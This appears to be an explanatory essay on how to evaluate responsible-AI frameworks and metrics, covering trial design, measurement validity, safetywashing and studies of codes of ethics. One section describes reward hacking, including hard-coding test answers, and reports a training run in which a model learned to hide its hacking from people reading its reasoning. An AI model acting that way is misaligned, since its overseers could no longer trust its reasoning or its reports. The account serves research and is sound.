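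Testers should not know which firms had the framework, and developers should not have access to the test data. The test sets must be large. With 400 ill patients in one group and 100 in the other, a model with a true miss rate of 15% in both groups would show a gap of more than five percentage points by chance about one time in five. The ministry should also record false alarms and overall accuracy, since a team can close a gap in miss rates by making either of these worse. Even a perfectly run trial would not establish that the measure captures what it is meant to.

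Researchers also have to check that the firms applied the framework, for example by asking what miss rates they calculated and when. The main analysis should keep every firm in the group to which the ministry assigned it, even if the firm ignored the framework. Firms that follow instructions are probably better run, and their models might have been better anyway, so leaving out the others would bias the comparison. A second analysis can look at how the results vary with use of the framework.

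The ministry would then follow the projects for at least a year after release, because developers will retrain many of the models and may drop the comparison once the researchers leave. It would also have to track the firms that quit. If firms with failing models quit more often when they have the framework, the results from the remaining firms will make the framework look better than it is.

Finally, the ministry has to consider where else the result would hold. Firms that volunteer for such a study may care more than most about ethics, and results from medical software companies may not apply to banks. Berman and colleagues note that a laboratory study with strict instructions gives clear evidence of cause and effect under artificial conditions, while a long study in several workplaces is closer to ordinary use but leaves more alternative explanations. They suggest making narrower claims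 and documenting the participants and their workplaces, so that readers can judge whether their own situation is similar.

### How many projects the study needs

Suppose half of all projects pass without the framework, and the ministry would consider an increase to 70% worthwhile. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, which statisticians call 80% *power*. It also wants no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference in either direction when there is none. If the projects were independent of each other, the number needed in each arm (each of the two groups) would be:

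n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.6 is the average of the two pass rates.

But projects from the same firm are not independent. They share managers, data and habits, so ten projects from one firm contain less information than ten from ten different firms. The *intra-firm correlation* expresses how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than projects from different firms to 1 for identical outcomes within each firm. With ten projects per firm and a correlation of 0.1, the ministry has to multiply the sample by:

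1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This gives about 177 projects in each arm, which rounds up to 18 firms, so the whole trial needs 36 firms and 360 projects. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that the ministry would have to check in a pilot study. The table shows how much the required sample size depends on such assumptions.

| Projects per firm | Intra-firm correlation | Pass rate with the framework | Projects per arm | Firms per arm |
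|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 70% | 177 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 70% | 270 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 70% | 345 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 60% | 738 | 74 |

Doubling the number of projects per firm reduces the number of firms needed by only four per arm, because the extra projects mostly repeat information from the first ten. At this correlation, the ministry would need about ten firms in each arm even with an unlimited number of projects per firm.

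The bottom row also shows why it matters whether firms apply the framework. If the framework raises the pass rate from 50% to 70% among firms that use it, but half the firms assigned to it ignore it, the average rises only to 60%. The ministry would then need 74 firms in each arm instead of 18. A trial with only 18 in each arm could easily fail to detect the improvement.

A trial of this size would be hard to organise, but possible. A single company couldn't run it, and most university researchers couldn't either, because they would have to persuade 36 firms to let outsiders test their unreleased models. A government or a large customer, such as a national health service, could make participation a condition of a contract.

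### When random assignment is not possible

Random assignment is valuable because firms that choose a framework differ from those that don't. They may have more money or more careful managers, or be recovering from a recent scandal. Randomization tends to even out these differences between the groups, including those nobody measured.

If every firm insists on getting the framework, the ministry can stagger the roll-out. It might divide 36 firms at random into four waves of nine and introduce the framework to a new wave every three months. Until the last wave starts, researchers can compare the firms that already have the framework with those still waiting. This suits large organisations, which often introduce new procedures in stages. But developers everywhere are getting better tools over the same period, so researchers have to separate the framework's effect from the general trend. Once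 the last wave has started, no comparison group is left, so researchers can learn little about long-term effects.

When firms have already chosen whether to adopt a framework, researchers can compare the change among adopters with the change among similar firms that did not adopt, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50% to 70% among adopters and from 48% to 60% among the others. A before-and-after comparison of adopters alone would put the framework's effect at 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 12-point rise among the other firms reduces the estimate to 8 points.

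This estimate is correct only if the adopters would also have risen by 12 points without the framework. Researchers can make this assumption more believable by showing that the two sets of firms had been improving at the same rate for several years before adoption, but they cannot prove it. If the adopters took up the framework after a scandal and hired a team of fairness specialists in the same month, the 8 points might be due to the specialists.

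A case study follows one organisation closely, through interviews, documents and observation. It can reveal why a framework failed, for instance that a manager filled in the checklist the night before release, but it cannot show how large an effect is, because nobody knows what the organisation would have done without the framework. Case studies are therefore most useful before a trial, when researchers are working out the theory of change, or afterwards, when they want to understand a disappointing result. Berman and colleagues suggest a related approach for situations with too many influences to control, in which researchers watch teams at work and look for conditions that go together with successful use, such as a workplace culture in which people take risks seriously.

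All these designs are especially hard to apply to AI, because experimenters usually assume that the thing they are testing stays the same, while software tools and developers' working habits change from month to month. Berman and colleagues do not think this rules out experiments. They point out that education researchers already cope with pupils changing classes, teachers' strikes and new policies during a study.

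### The model from education

Berman and colleagues take much of their inspiration from the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education's research institute set up to judge evaluations of teaching methods and school programmes. A head teacher choosing a reading course can consult its reviews instead of reading dozens of studies of uneven quality.

Documents from 2008 show that reviewers at the What Works Clearinghouse first discarded studies that were off topic, used poor outcome measures or reported too little data. They then rated the rest by how well each could establish cause and effect. Only randomised trials without severe problems counted as strong designs. Badly flawed trials counted as weak ones, as did sound non-randomised studies that had made their groups comparable. To rate a programme, reviewers also considered the size of its effect, whether chance could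 explain it, the quality of the studies' designs and whether their results were consistent. The organisation has revised its standards several times since, and its *Handbooks & Reviewer Resources* page lists a 2022 version as current.

Under the 2008 rules, the ministry's trial with 36 firms could earn the top rating. A comparison of adopters with similar non-adopters could qualify as weaker evidence. A survey showing that developers felt more confident after using a checklist would not qualify, because it has no comparison group.

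When Berman and colleagues searched in 2022, they found no central collection of evaluations of responsible AI tools, or even of the tools themselves. Copying the education model would also require agreed outcome measures, like the test scores schools use, and proper comparison groups. Researchers in responsible AI have not settled on such measures or worked out what a proper comparison group would be. Even in education, critics complain that a narrow focus on learning outcomes can end up measuring how well pupils take tests.

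The American example also shows how much such a body depends on political support. The Trump administration cancelled many education research contracts in early 2025. By June it was restoring the contract to operate the clearinghouse's website but none of those for producing new content, according to KQED's *Education Department Reinstates Some Research and Data Activities*. Reviewing later resumed, and Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026) counted 271 new reviews between October 2025 and February 2026. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Education published an adviser's recommendation to narrow the clearinghouse's work to practice guides and tools. Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) noted that the department did not commit to the adviser's proposals.

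### A published plan for testing a framework

A few framework designers have begun to plan for evaluation. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a framework of automatic checkpoints, or "gates", and includes a detailed protocol for testing them.

The gates operate during data collection, model training, release and later monitoring. At each stage, one gate checks numerical measures such as differences between groups, a second checks legal and procedural requirements such as consent, and a third checks energy and water use. If a proposed change to the system fails a check, the software can block the change until someone has dealt with the problem.

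The protocol's main outcomes are how often a gate blocks a safe change and how often it lets a risky one through. To estimate these rates, researchers would collect 150 proposed changes, such as new data or an edited safety filter, and 40 incidents from systems already in use. Two reviewers would independently label every item safe or risky without knowing the gates' decisions, and a third would settle disagreements. The researchers would then compare the gates' decisions with the labels, and with decisions made without gates, either on the same items or on similar ones in the past.

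Suppose the reviewers label 120 of the 150 changes safe and 30 risky. If the gates block 6 of the safe ones and pass 3 of the risky ones, the error rates are 5% and 10%. With only 30 risky changes, the true value of the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Catapang plans to report the rates separately for each stage and each measure, which would divide the 30 into smaller groups. The protocol's justification for the sample size assumes "moderate effect sizes" and gives no estimate of how many changes will be risky.

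Several parts of the plan are good. Reviewers do not know what the gates decided, so they cannot simply agree with the software. Researchers must stop at the planned sample size or on a date set beforehand, so they cannot keep collecting data until the results look favourable. They must also report any departure from the plan and repeat the analysis with stricter and looser thresholds.

Thresholds need to be fixed precisely. In one of Catapang's illustrations, a customer service chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another, a difference of 0.10. Catapang writes that the gate would flag this result, but the threshold is "greater than 0.1", which 0.10 does not meet if read literally. A team that noticed this afterwards could choose whichever reading it preferred.

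Catapang calls the protocol preregistered but does not name a public registry, and leaves the exact thresholds for a time-stamped file that researchers create "prior to analysis". They could therefore look at the data before setting the thresholds. The protocol works better as a template that a company would complete and register before collecting any data.

The rule for disagreements between reviewers also needs to change. The protocol uses Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance. If kappa stays below 0.6 after the reviewers have discussed their standards, researchers must exclude the "item" from the main analysis. But kappa describes agreement across a whole set of items, so researchers can't use it to decide which one to exclude. Excluding the disputed items would be no better, because they are probably the hardest cases and the gates would look more accurate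 without them.

Even with these faults corrected, the study would mainly show whether the gates' decisions match those of expert reviewers. A blocked change never reaches users, so nobody can observe the harm it would have caused, and the 40 incidents cannot include harms that went unnoticed. The protocol would measure changes in risk scores and how quickly problems come to light, but it does not randomly assign teams or firms to work with the gates. Where researchers use past decisions instead, any improvement might have some other cause. They would also have to study separately whether developers learn to get around the gates, a danger that Catapang acknowledges.

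Catapang had not carried out the protocol when the paper appeared in 2026, so the paper contains no results. Catapang writes that claims about the framework's effectiveness remain untested until someone carries it out.

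## Whether a score shows that a principle is satisfied

The hospital's screening model passes its fairness test now that the developers have lowered the threshold for group B. Passing is evidence of fairness only if the gap in miss rates is a good measure of fairness. People can't observe fairness directly, so they can't check the measure by comparing the gap with fairness itself. Social scientists have the same problem with intelligence and social class, and have developed ways of judging measures of them. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these methods to AI.

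### Reliability and construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach call an unobservable quality a *construct*. To measure one, researchers pick something observable and assume how it relates to the construct. For instance, they may use income to measure social position, which will understate the position of a rich artist with a low income.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives similar results for similar inputs, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

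*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the quality it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and insist that it is always a matter of degree. The table applies these aspects to the hospital's gap in miss rates and to the *fidelity score*, a measure of explanations. To calculate a fidelity score, testers hide the inputs listed as influential in an explanation and see how much worse the model performs.

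| Aspect of validity | Question | Gap in miss rates | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | The gap should be larger for groups with little training data | An explanation that names the patient's record number should score low |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole quality and nothing else? | It omits false alarms and access to the scan | It omits whether anyone understands the explanation |
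| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same quality? | Compare it with a gap based on scanning everyone | Try it on a simple model that the testers fully understand |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other quality? | The disease may be at an earlier stage in one group | Hiding inputs may produce patients unlike any in the training data |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Late diagnoses in each group | How often doctors notice the model's mistakes |
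| Hypothesis | Does it fit well-supported beliefs about the quality? | More data from group B should narrow the gap | Real explanations should beat random ones |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Developers could close the gap by missing more patients in group A | Developers may prefer explanations that name many inputs |

The most serious problem with measuring the miss-rate gap may be the hospital's records. The developers count a patient as ill if the records contain a diagnosis, so an ill person whom no doctor ever diagnosed counts as healthy. Suppose group B has worse access to doctors, and 25 of its members in the test set have the disease without a diagnosis. The model learned from the same kind of records, so it misses 20 of these 25. It also misses 15 of the 100 patients with a diagnosis. Its true miss rate in group B is therefore 35 out of 125, or 28%, although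 the measured rate is 15%. If group A's measured rate of 15% is correct, the gap is 13 percentage points and the model should have failed the test.

Real systems have had this fault. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American models that select patients for extra medical support. Many use the cost of a patient's care to measure the patient's need for it. Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients who were equally ill. In one model studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, has a similar problem. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with another program that also relies on arrests would make both look more valid than they are.

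The gap is also not very reliable, because group B has so few ill patients. About one in five models with equal miss rates of 15% would fail by chance alone, compared with about one in twenty if each group had 400 ill patients.

The fidelity score has different weaknesses. Suppose the hospital's software names age, smoking and a blood value as the main influences on the risk scores. When testers replace all three with average values, the model detects 250 of the 500 ill patients instead of 425. When they replace three inputs chosen at random, it still detects 410. The model evidently relies on the inputs that the explanation named. But if the records also contain each patient's year of birth, replacing age alone may change the results very little, and a correct explanation that named only age would then get a poor score.

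More importantly, the hospital promised explanations for doctors and patients, and a list of 40 laboratory codes can have excellent fidelity without helping either. A more direct test would show doctors some explanations and ask them to predict how the model will score new patients. Researchers can make such checks when they introduce a measure. For example, *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a measure of the stereotypes conveyed by search results, includes experiments on reliability and a discussion of what else the score might pick up.

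### From a score to a harm

Even a valid measure of a model may be a long way from anything that happens to a person. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, connect the two with a sequence of five terms, which they take from safety engineering. In the hospital's case, they would apply as follows:

- The *attribute* is an observable property of the system, here the way missed cases are distributed between the groups.
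- The *measure* is the gap in miss rates.
- The *criterion* is a gap of at most five percentage points.
- The *hazard* is the dangerous condition that exists when the attribute is out of bounds. Ill people in group B are then more likely to go without a scan.
- The *harm* is what someone suffers as a result, such as a diagnosis that comes too late to treat the disease.

A hazard doesn't always lead to harm, since a patient the model misses may see a doctor for another reason and be diagnosed anyway. Harm can also occur when every measure is within bounds, for example if the invitation letters go to old addresses.

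Rismani and colleagues examined how much of this sequence existing measures cover. They looked for papers that propose ways to measure the eleven principles identified by Jobin and colleagues. Their first search of two large computing libraries returned more than 8,000 results, so they tested 108 narrower queries and kept 22, which returned 1,677 papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. They added another 350 from references and expert recommendations. They report screening 1,618 papers after removing 436 duplicates, although their figures leave 1,591. At least two of four researchers judged each title and abstract. The team then read 593 papers in full and kept 257, which contained 791 measures.

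About 90% of the measures concern four principles: fairness (367 measures), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84). The other seven principles have 79 measures in total. Most measures also cover only part of a system. Of all the measures, 57.3% cover the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interact with the output and 16.2% the data, with some covering more than one of these. Among the fairness measures, 87.5% concern the model or its output, so they would not detect a problem with the hospital's invitation letters.

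The researchers also matched each measure to the kind of harm it is meant to warn of.

| Kind of harm | Measures | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal: loss of privacy, control or well-being | 231 (29.2%) | How accurately an attacker can infer a private fact |
| Social system: large-scale effects on society or the environment | 205 (25.9%) | Carbon emissions from training |
| Allocative: loss of resources or opportunities | 198 (25.0%) | Ratio of loan approvals between groups |
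| Representational: reinforcement of stereotypes and social hierarchies | 104 (13.1%) | Strength of stereotyped associations in a model |
| Quality of service: worse performance for some groups | 53 (6.7%) | Difference in F1 score between groups |

The totals don't show some large gaps. Every measure of social system harm covers either the environment or people's lack of information, such as not understanding how a system works, so none covers effects on culture, politics or the economy. No interpersonal measure covers violence that technology makes easier. The team had to classify measures by how their authors described them. The hospital's gap in miss rates, for example, could count as allocative harm or as poor quality of service, so small differences between the rows mean little.

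Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced. For example, the HONEST score is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive words, not a measure of who reads those words or how the words affect them. The lack of such cases may be partly because the review covers papers that propose measures, and following up on users would often be a later project. But the finding still means that researchers usually introduce measures without this evidence.

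Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set the threshold. Some criteria were too vague to apply, such as the idea that good explanations should be "sparse". Rismani and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the setting, so a paper cannot always supply it. The lack of evidence about harm makes it harder for anyone else to set one. The hospital's threshold of five points is little more than a guess, because the hospital doesn't know how many late diagnoses result from each percentage point of the gap. If it did, it could decide how many it was prepared to accept.

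Another 137 measures rely on self-reports, such as how much people say they trust a system. These are closer to users' experience, but a patient can trust a bad model. No paper explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring, though a few tracked energy use or emissions during training and deployment.

The review leaves out unpublished measures, and its search ended before many of today's tests of general-purpose language models existed. One researcher classified most of the collection alone, after a colleague helped with the first 100.

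### Scores that mostly track general ability

Safety tests of language models can lack discriminant validity. A more capable model may do better on a safety test because it does better on almost any test. A company could then build a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this practice and offers a way to detect tests that are open to it.

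They began by giving 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread, and combined them into one number per model:

capabilities score = w₁ × result on test 1 + … + w₁₂ × result on test 12

Principal component analysis, a standard technique, sets the weights so that this number reflects as much of the variation between models as possible, here 70.8%. The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behaviour.

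| Safety test | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps in the information with stereotypes | −0.37 |
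| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. The first three safety tests therefore look much like additional tests of ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS behaves this way because it tests moral knowledge, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what models tend to do. They warn against relying on this distinction without checking each test. They also describe the last two correlations as low, but −0.67 is a strong correlation, and it means that the more capable models in this sample were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

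Two tests of calibration can rank the same models in opposite orders. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 60% confident on each of 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, while another is 90% confident on each and gets 95 right. The first has a calibration error of zero and the second an error of five percentage points. But the second has the better Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. It scores 0.05 against the first model's 0.24, and lower is better. This is because the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy among language models, compared with 0.201 for a form of calibration error.

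These results show that a company needs more than a higher ETHICS score to claim that its safety work succeeded. They don't show that ETHICS fails to measure moral knowledge, since more capable models may also know more about morality, just as better readers may know more history. Jacobs and Wallach give a more careful version of the test, under which two measures should be correlated only as far as the qualities they measure are related. The result then depends on how closely ability and moral knowledge should be related. A correlation across models can't settle that, especially since the companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training.

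Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either. With only 26 models, the true correlation may not be low. The 0.33 measured for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to just over 0.6, and the uncertainty is probably greater because several models share a developer.

The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, so the individual correlations may have changed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a later survey of 373 studies, still describes the relationship between capability scores and safety as under-characterised. It also cites a separate study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found high or very high "saturation" in 29 of them, meaning that the top models' scores were so close together that small differences meant little. Another review, of 445 articles about benchmarks,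 found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. A customer who chooses between two leading models based on a one-point difference on a safety benchmark could easily be choosing by chance.

### Scores that people try to improve

A measure that works well when nobody is trying to influence it can fail once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The American school districts that judged teachers by test scores gave them a reason to "teach to the test", and Jacobs and Wallach report that schools also manipulated their scores. Training an AI model creates a similar pressure because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever earns a higher reward.

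Google described a clear case in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, getting a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

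Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. A measure of cheating based on those words would have shown a great improvement. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

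In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking. The run was small and was not part of any production model's training, so it can't show how common the problem is.

A measure can also become misleading without deception. If the hospital trains 20 versions of its model and picks the one with the smallest gap in miss rates, its choice will partly reflect luck on that test set, and the gap will probably be wider among new patients. Ulurmak and Kurban use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that separates this effect of selection from other failures, including deliberate gaming. They warn that a misleading score alone doesn't show which failure occurred, because each needs evidence of its own mechanism. The hospital,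 for example, can test for luck by checking the chosen model on new patients. Google needed its comparison run to show that the penalty was responsible.

### Whose answers count as correct

A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones. This is straightforward for arithmetic, but for a moral question someone has to decide which answer is right. In *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (2022), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is cannot exist, because it would depend on a moral standard that it can't supply. They recommend talking about values rather than ethics, because that forces developers to say whose values they mean.

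On this view, a model that scores 90% on a test of moral judgement agrees with the people who wrote the answers 90% of the time. Adding more questions would make that percentage more precise, but it wouldn't make their answers any more correct. Having thousands of people vote on the answers wouldn't guarantee that they were correct either, unless the majority is always right about morality.

Jacobs and Wallach reach a milder conclusion about fairness. They call it *essentially contested*, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. Disputes over fairness formulas, such as the one about which of COMPAS's errors matter, are therefore often about values, and presenting them as mathematical hides the choice of values from the defendants and patients it affects. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding of fairness they are using, whereas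 researchers in some social science traditions would refuse to measure fairness until everyone agreed on what it meant. They also note that comparisons between groups can't capture every understanding, because some depend on ideas of justice that reach beyond any one system.

The argument against ethics benchmarks is persuasive when the score is supposed to show that a system is ethical overall. It matters less when people with different moral views already agree on a minimum standard. The hospital that wants equal miss rates and the one that wants equal false alarm rates disagree about what fairness is, but both might accept that no model should miss ill patients in one group twice as often as in another without a medical reason. The original screening model did this, so it would fail for both hospitals.

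Someone still has to check that the agreement exists, by asking patients as well as hospitals. People may also agree on a minimum only while it is vague, and disagree once they have to choose between a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1.5. Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because the standard is a minimum and a model that passes may still be unfair in ways that half of its patients would object to. Jacobs and Wallach worry that people will adopt a system without scrutiny once someone has labelled it "fair". The hospital could avoid this by reporting the two miss rates and the standard it used, without calling the model "fair".

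## What tests of frameworks and tools have found

Researchers have tested few tools for responsible AI and even fewer frameworks. Most of the tests measure whether people can use a tool, but not whether any AI system improves as a result. A few studies examine how people behave, covering a professional code of ethics, a decision method for student projects, and the conditions under which managers and ethics teams work. None of them compares harm to users when a framework is used and when it isn't.

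### How much testing exists

Kuehnert and colleagues identified 226 tools from an initial set of 1,313 papers. They looked for any sign that a tool's creators had checked its usability or effectiveness, and found one for 82 tools (36.3%). The paper reports 151 untested tools (63.7%), but 63.7% of 226 is 144, which is also 226 minus 82.

The researchers define a check broadly, counting pilots in real organisations, hypothetical cases that the creators worked through on paper, and tests of whether the software runs. They don't say how many of the 82 tools had a pilot, but the share tried on a real project before publication is probably well below 36.3%. Their examples of validated tools include the European checklist ALTAI, which comes with a disclaimer of any guarantee.

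Experts built some of the untested tools in consultation with the people concerned, and Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that these experts saw no need for a further check. Consultation makes a tool more likely to address real problems, but only a test can show whether developers who use it change anything.

Of the 82 tested tools, 78.0% address the work of developers, but only 18.3% address that of an organisation's leaders and 9.8% that of the communities an AI system affects. The shortage of tools for leaders matters because a developer can use a tool to discover that a model misses too many patients in one group, but a leader usually decides whether to postpone the launch.

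Berman and colleagues read fewer publications but examined the tests more closely. They found 243 candidate tools in 2022 and set aside 98, including 17 that were frameworks or sets of principles too general to apply directly. From the remaining 145, they chose 27 tools, described in 37 publications. They chose for variety, so their percentages do not apply to the whole field. Kuehnert and colleagues also excluded high-level guidance, so neither review can show how many frameworks have evidence behind them.

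The most common ways to evaluate a tool were workshops, which nine of the 37 publications used, and worked examples, which seven used. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and not all of them tested it. One team tried a workshop guide in a classroom and another ran a series of pilot workshops, and both described their results as "initial effectiveness". A third publication credited its guide with societal impact because it helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth only pointed out that usability measures capture just part of what makes a project succeed.

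In one usability test, almost half the participants couldn't correctly interpret what a model had done, even with the help of a tool meant to explain it. Such tools are unlikely to improve users' decisions if users misread them.

Good results are harder to interpret because most of these evaluations test people working alone, often on a public dataset such as US census records from 1994, whereas real developers work in teams. In one study, participants made decisions for an imaginary team whose analysis was given to them as a finished file, so they had no teammates who could argue with them about the deadline.

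Making a tool easier to use may make it less effective. Several creators wanted their tools to fit into existing routines with little or no extra programming, although they had built the tools because those routines were not good enough. One team compared an automated tool with an interactive one and warned that automation saves time but may leave users with less understanding, because they explore less. If the hospital's developers could produce a fairness report with one click, they would probably rate the tool highly, but they might never look at the records of the patients in group B whom the model missed.

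Companies may also run tests that they don't publish. Berman and colleagues used only public documents, reasoning that outsiders choosing a tool have no other information. Industry created 15 of the 27 tools, so unpublished results could be fairly common, and outsiders can't tell whether they are better or worse than the published ones.

A third review, *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Flatås, Nordsteien and colleagues, 2025), covers a different subject, AI systems that are supposed to behave morally without human intervention. The search returned 6,752 articles, relevant or not, and the review kept 59 of them, so the ratio of less than 1% is not the share of ethical frameworks that researchers have tested. Flatås and colleagues concluded that this work is still largely experimental and that most studies program a single moral principle or one aspect of an ethical theory. These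 findings are of little use in judging whether a hospital's staff would build a better screening model with a framework than without one.

### A code of ethics tested on developers

In 2018 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does. The code covers all software, not just AI, but the researchers randomly chose who would see it, which gives clearer evidence of cause and effect than a survey or case study can.

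The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

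All participants then considered 11 short dilemmas adapted from questions on an online forum for programmers and from an earlier study of business students. In one, a developer could finish some work at home by copying the company's data to a personal drive, or stay late at the office. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. They tracked whether students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

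The table shows professionals' answers to three of the dilemmas.

| Answer | Saw the ACM code (49 people) | Did not (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would copy the data to a personal drive | 5 (10%) | 6 (11%) |
| Would write software that cheats on an official test | 21 (43%) | 21 (38%) |
| Chose the first action in another dilemma, on intellectual property | 35 (71%) | 28 (50%) |

The difference in the last row was not significant after the researchers corrected for having tested 11 dilemmas. Taken alone, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. But even if the code had no effect, there would be roughly a 43% chance that at least one of 11 independent tests would appear significant at the usual 5% level.

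The absence of a significant difference does not show that the code has no effect, because the groups were small. If about half the people choose each action, the smallest difference that an experiment with 49 and 56 people has an 80% chance of detecting is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 49 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 56) ≈ 0.27

That is 27 percentage points, and correcting for 11 dilemmas raises it further. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. If the code changed the decisions of ten in every hundred developers, that would be an excellent result, since showing people a page of text takes almost no effort. But the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting that effect on a given dilemma. The answers about cheating software are compatible with the code reducing the share of professionals willing to write it by 13 percentage points, and also with the code increasing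 that share by 24 points.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have given significant results. They also tested each dilemma separately and asked only whether the two groups answered differently. If they had decided beforehand which action the code favoured in each dilemma, they could have given each participant a score out of 11. These scores might have revealed small shifts in the same direction that were too weak to detect on any one dilemma.

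Members of the comparison group had just read that their new company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal rather than with no mention of ethics. Also, 24 of the students and 39 of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, so seeing it may only have reminded them of it.

Finally, the experiment recorded only what participants said they would do. People may answer a questionnaire more scrupulously than they would act under a deadline, in which case the experiment would overstate how ethical both groups were. A code may also have effects that a questionnaire doesn't measure. For example, a developer could cite it when refusing an order, or a team could argue about it for months.

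A short look at a general code probably does not greatly change what developers say they would do. McNamara and colleagues report that several studies in other professions found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, while others found no significant effect.

In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) cite the experiment to support the much stronger conclusion that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. They also cite interviews at three Finnish health care start-ups, where developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. One interviewee described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule. The interviews show that staff at three firms could hold a principle without acting on it, but they don't show what those firms would have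 done with a guideline, or with a better one.

The three philosophers want AI developers to work under legal duties, as doctors do. They sensibly expect this to work better because a doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise, while the ACM cannot stop anyone from programming. But McNamara and colleagues did not vary the consequences of a bad decision, so their result is not evidence for or against regulation.

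### Developers who remembered a scandal

One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed some diesel cars to pollute less only when the software detected an official test. After the questionnaire, McNamara and colleagues asked participants whether any dilemma had reminded them of a news story, and 19 students mentioned the scandal. None of them had said they would write the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013).

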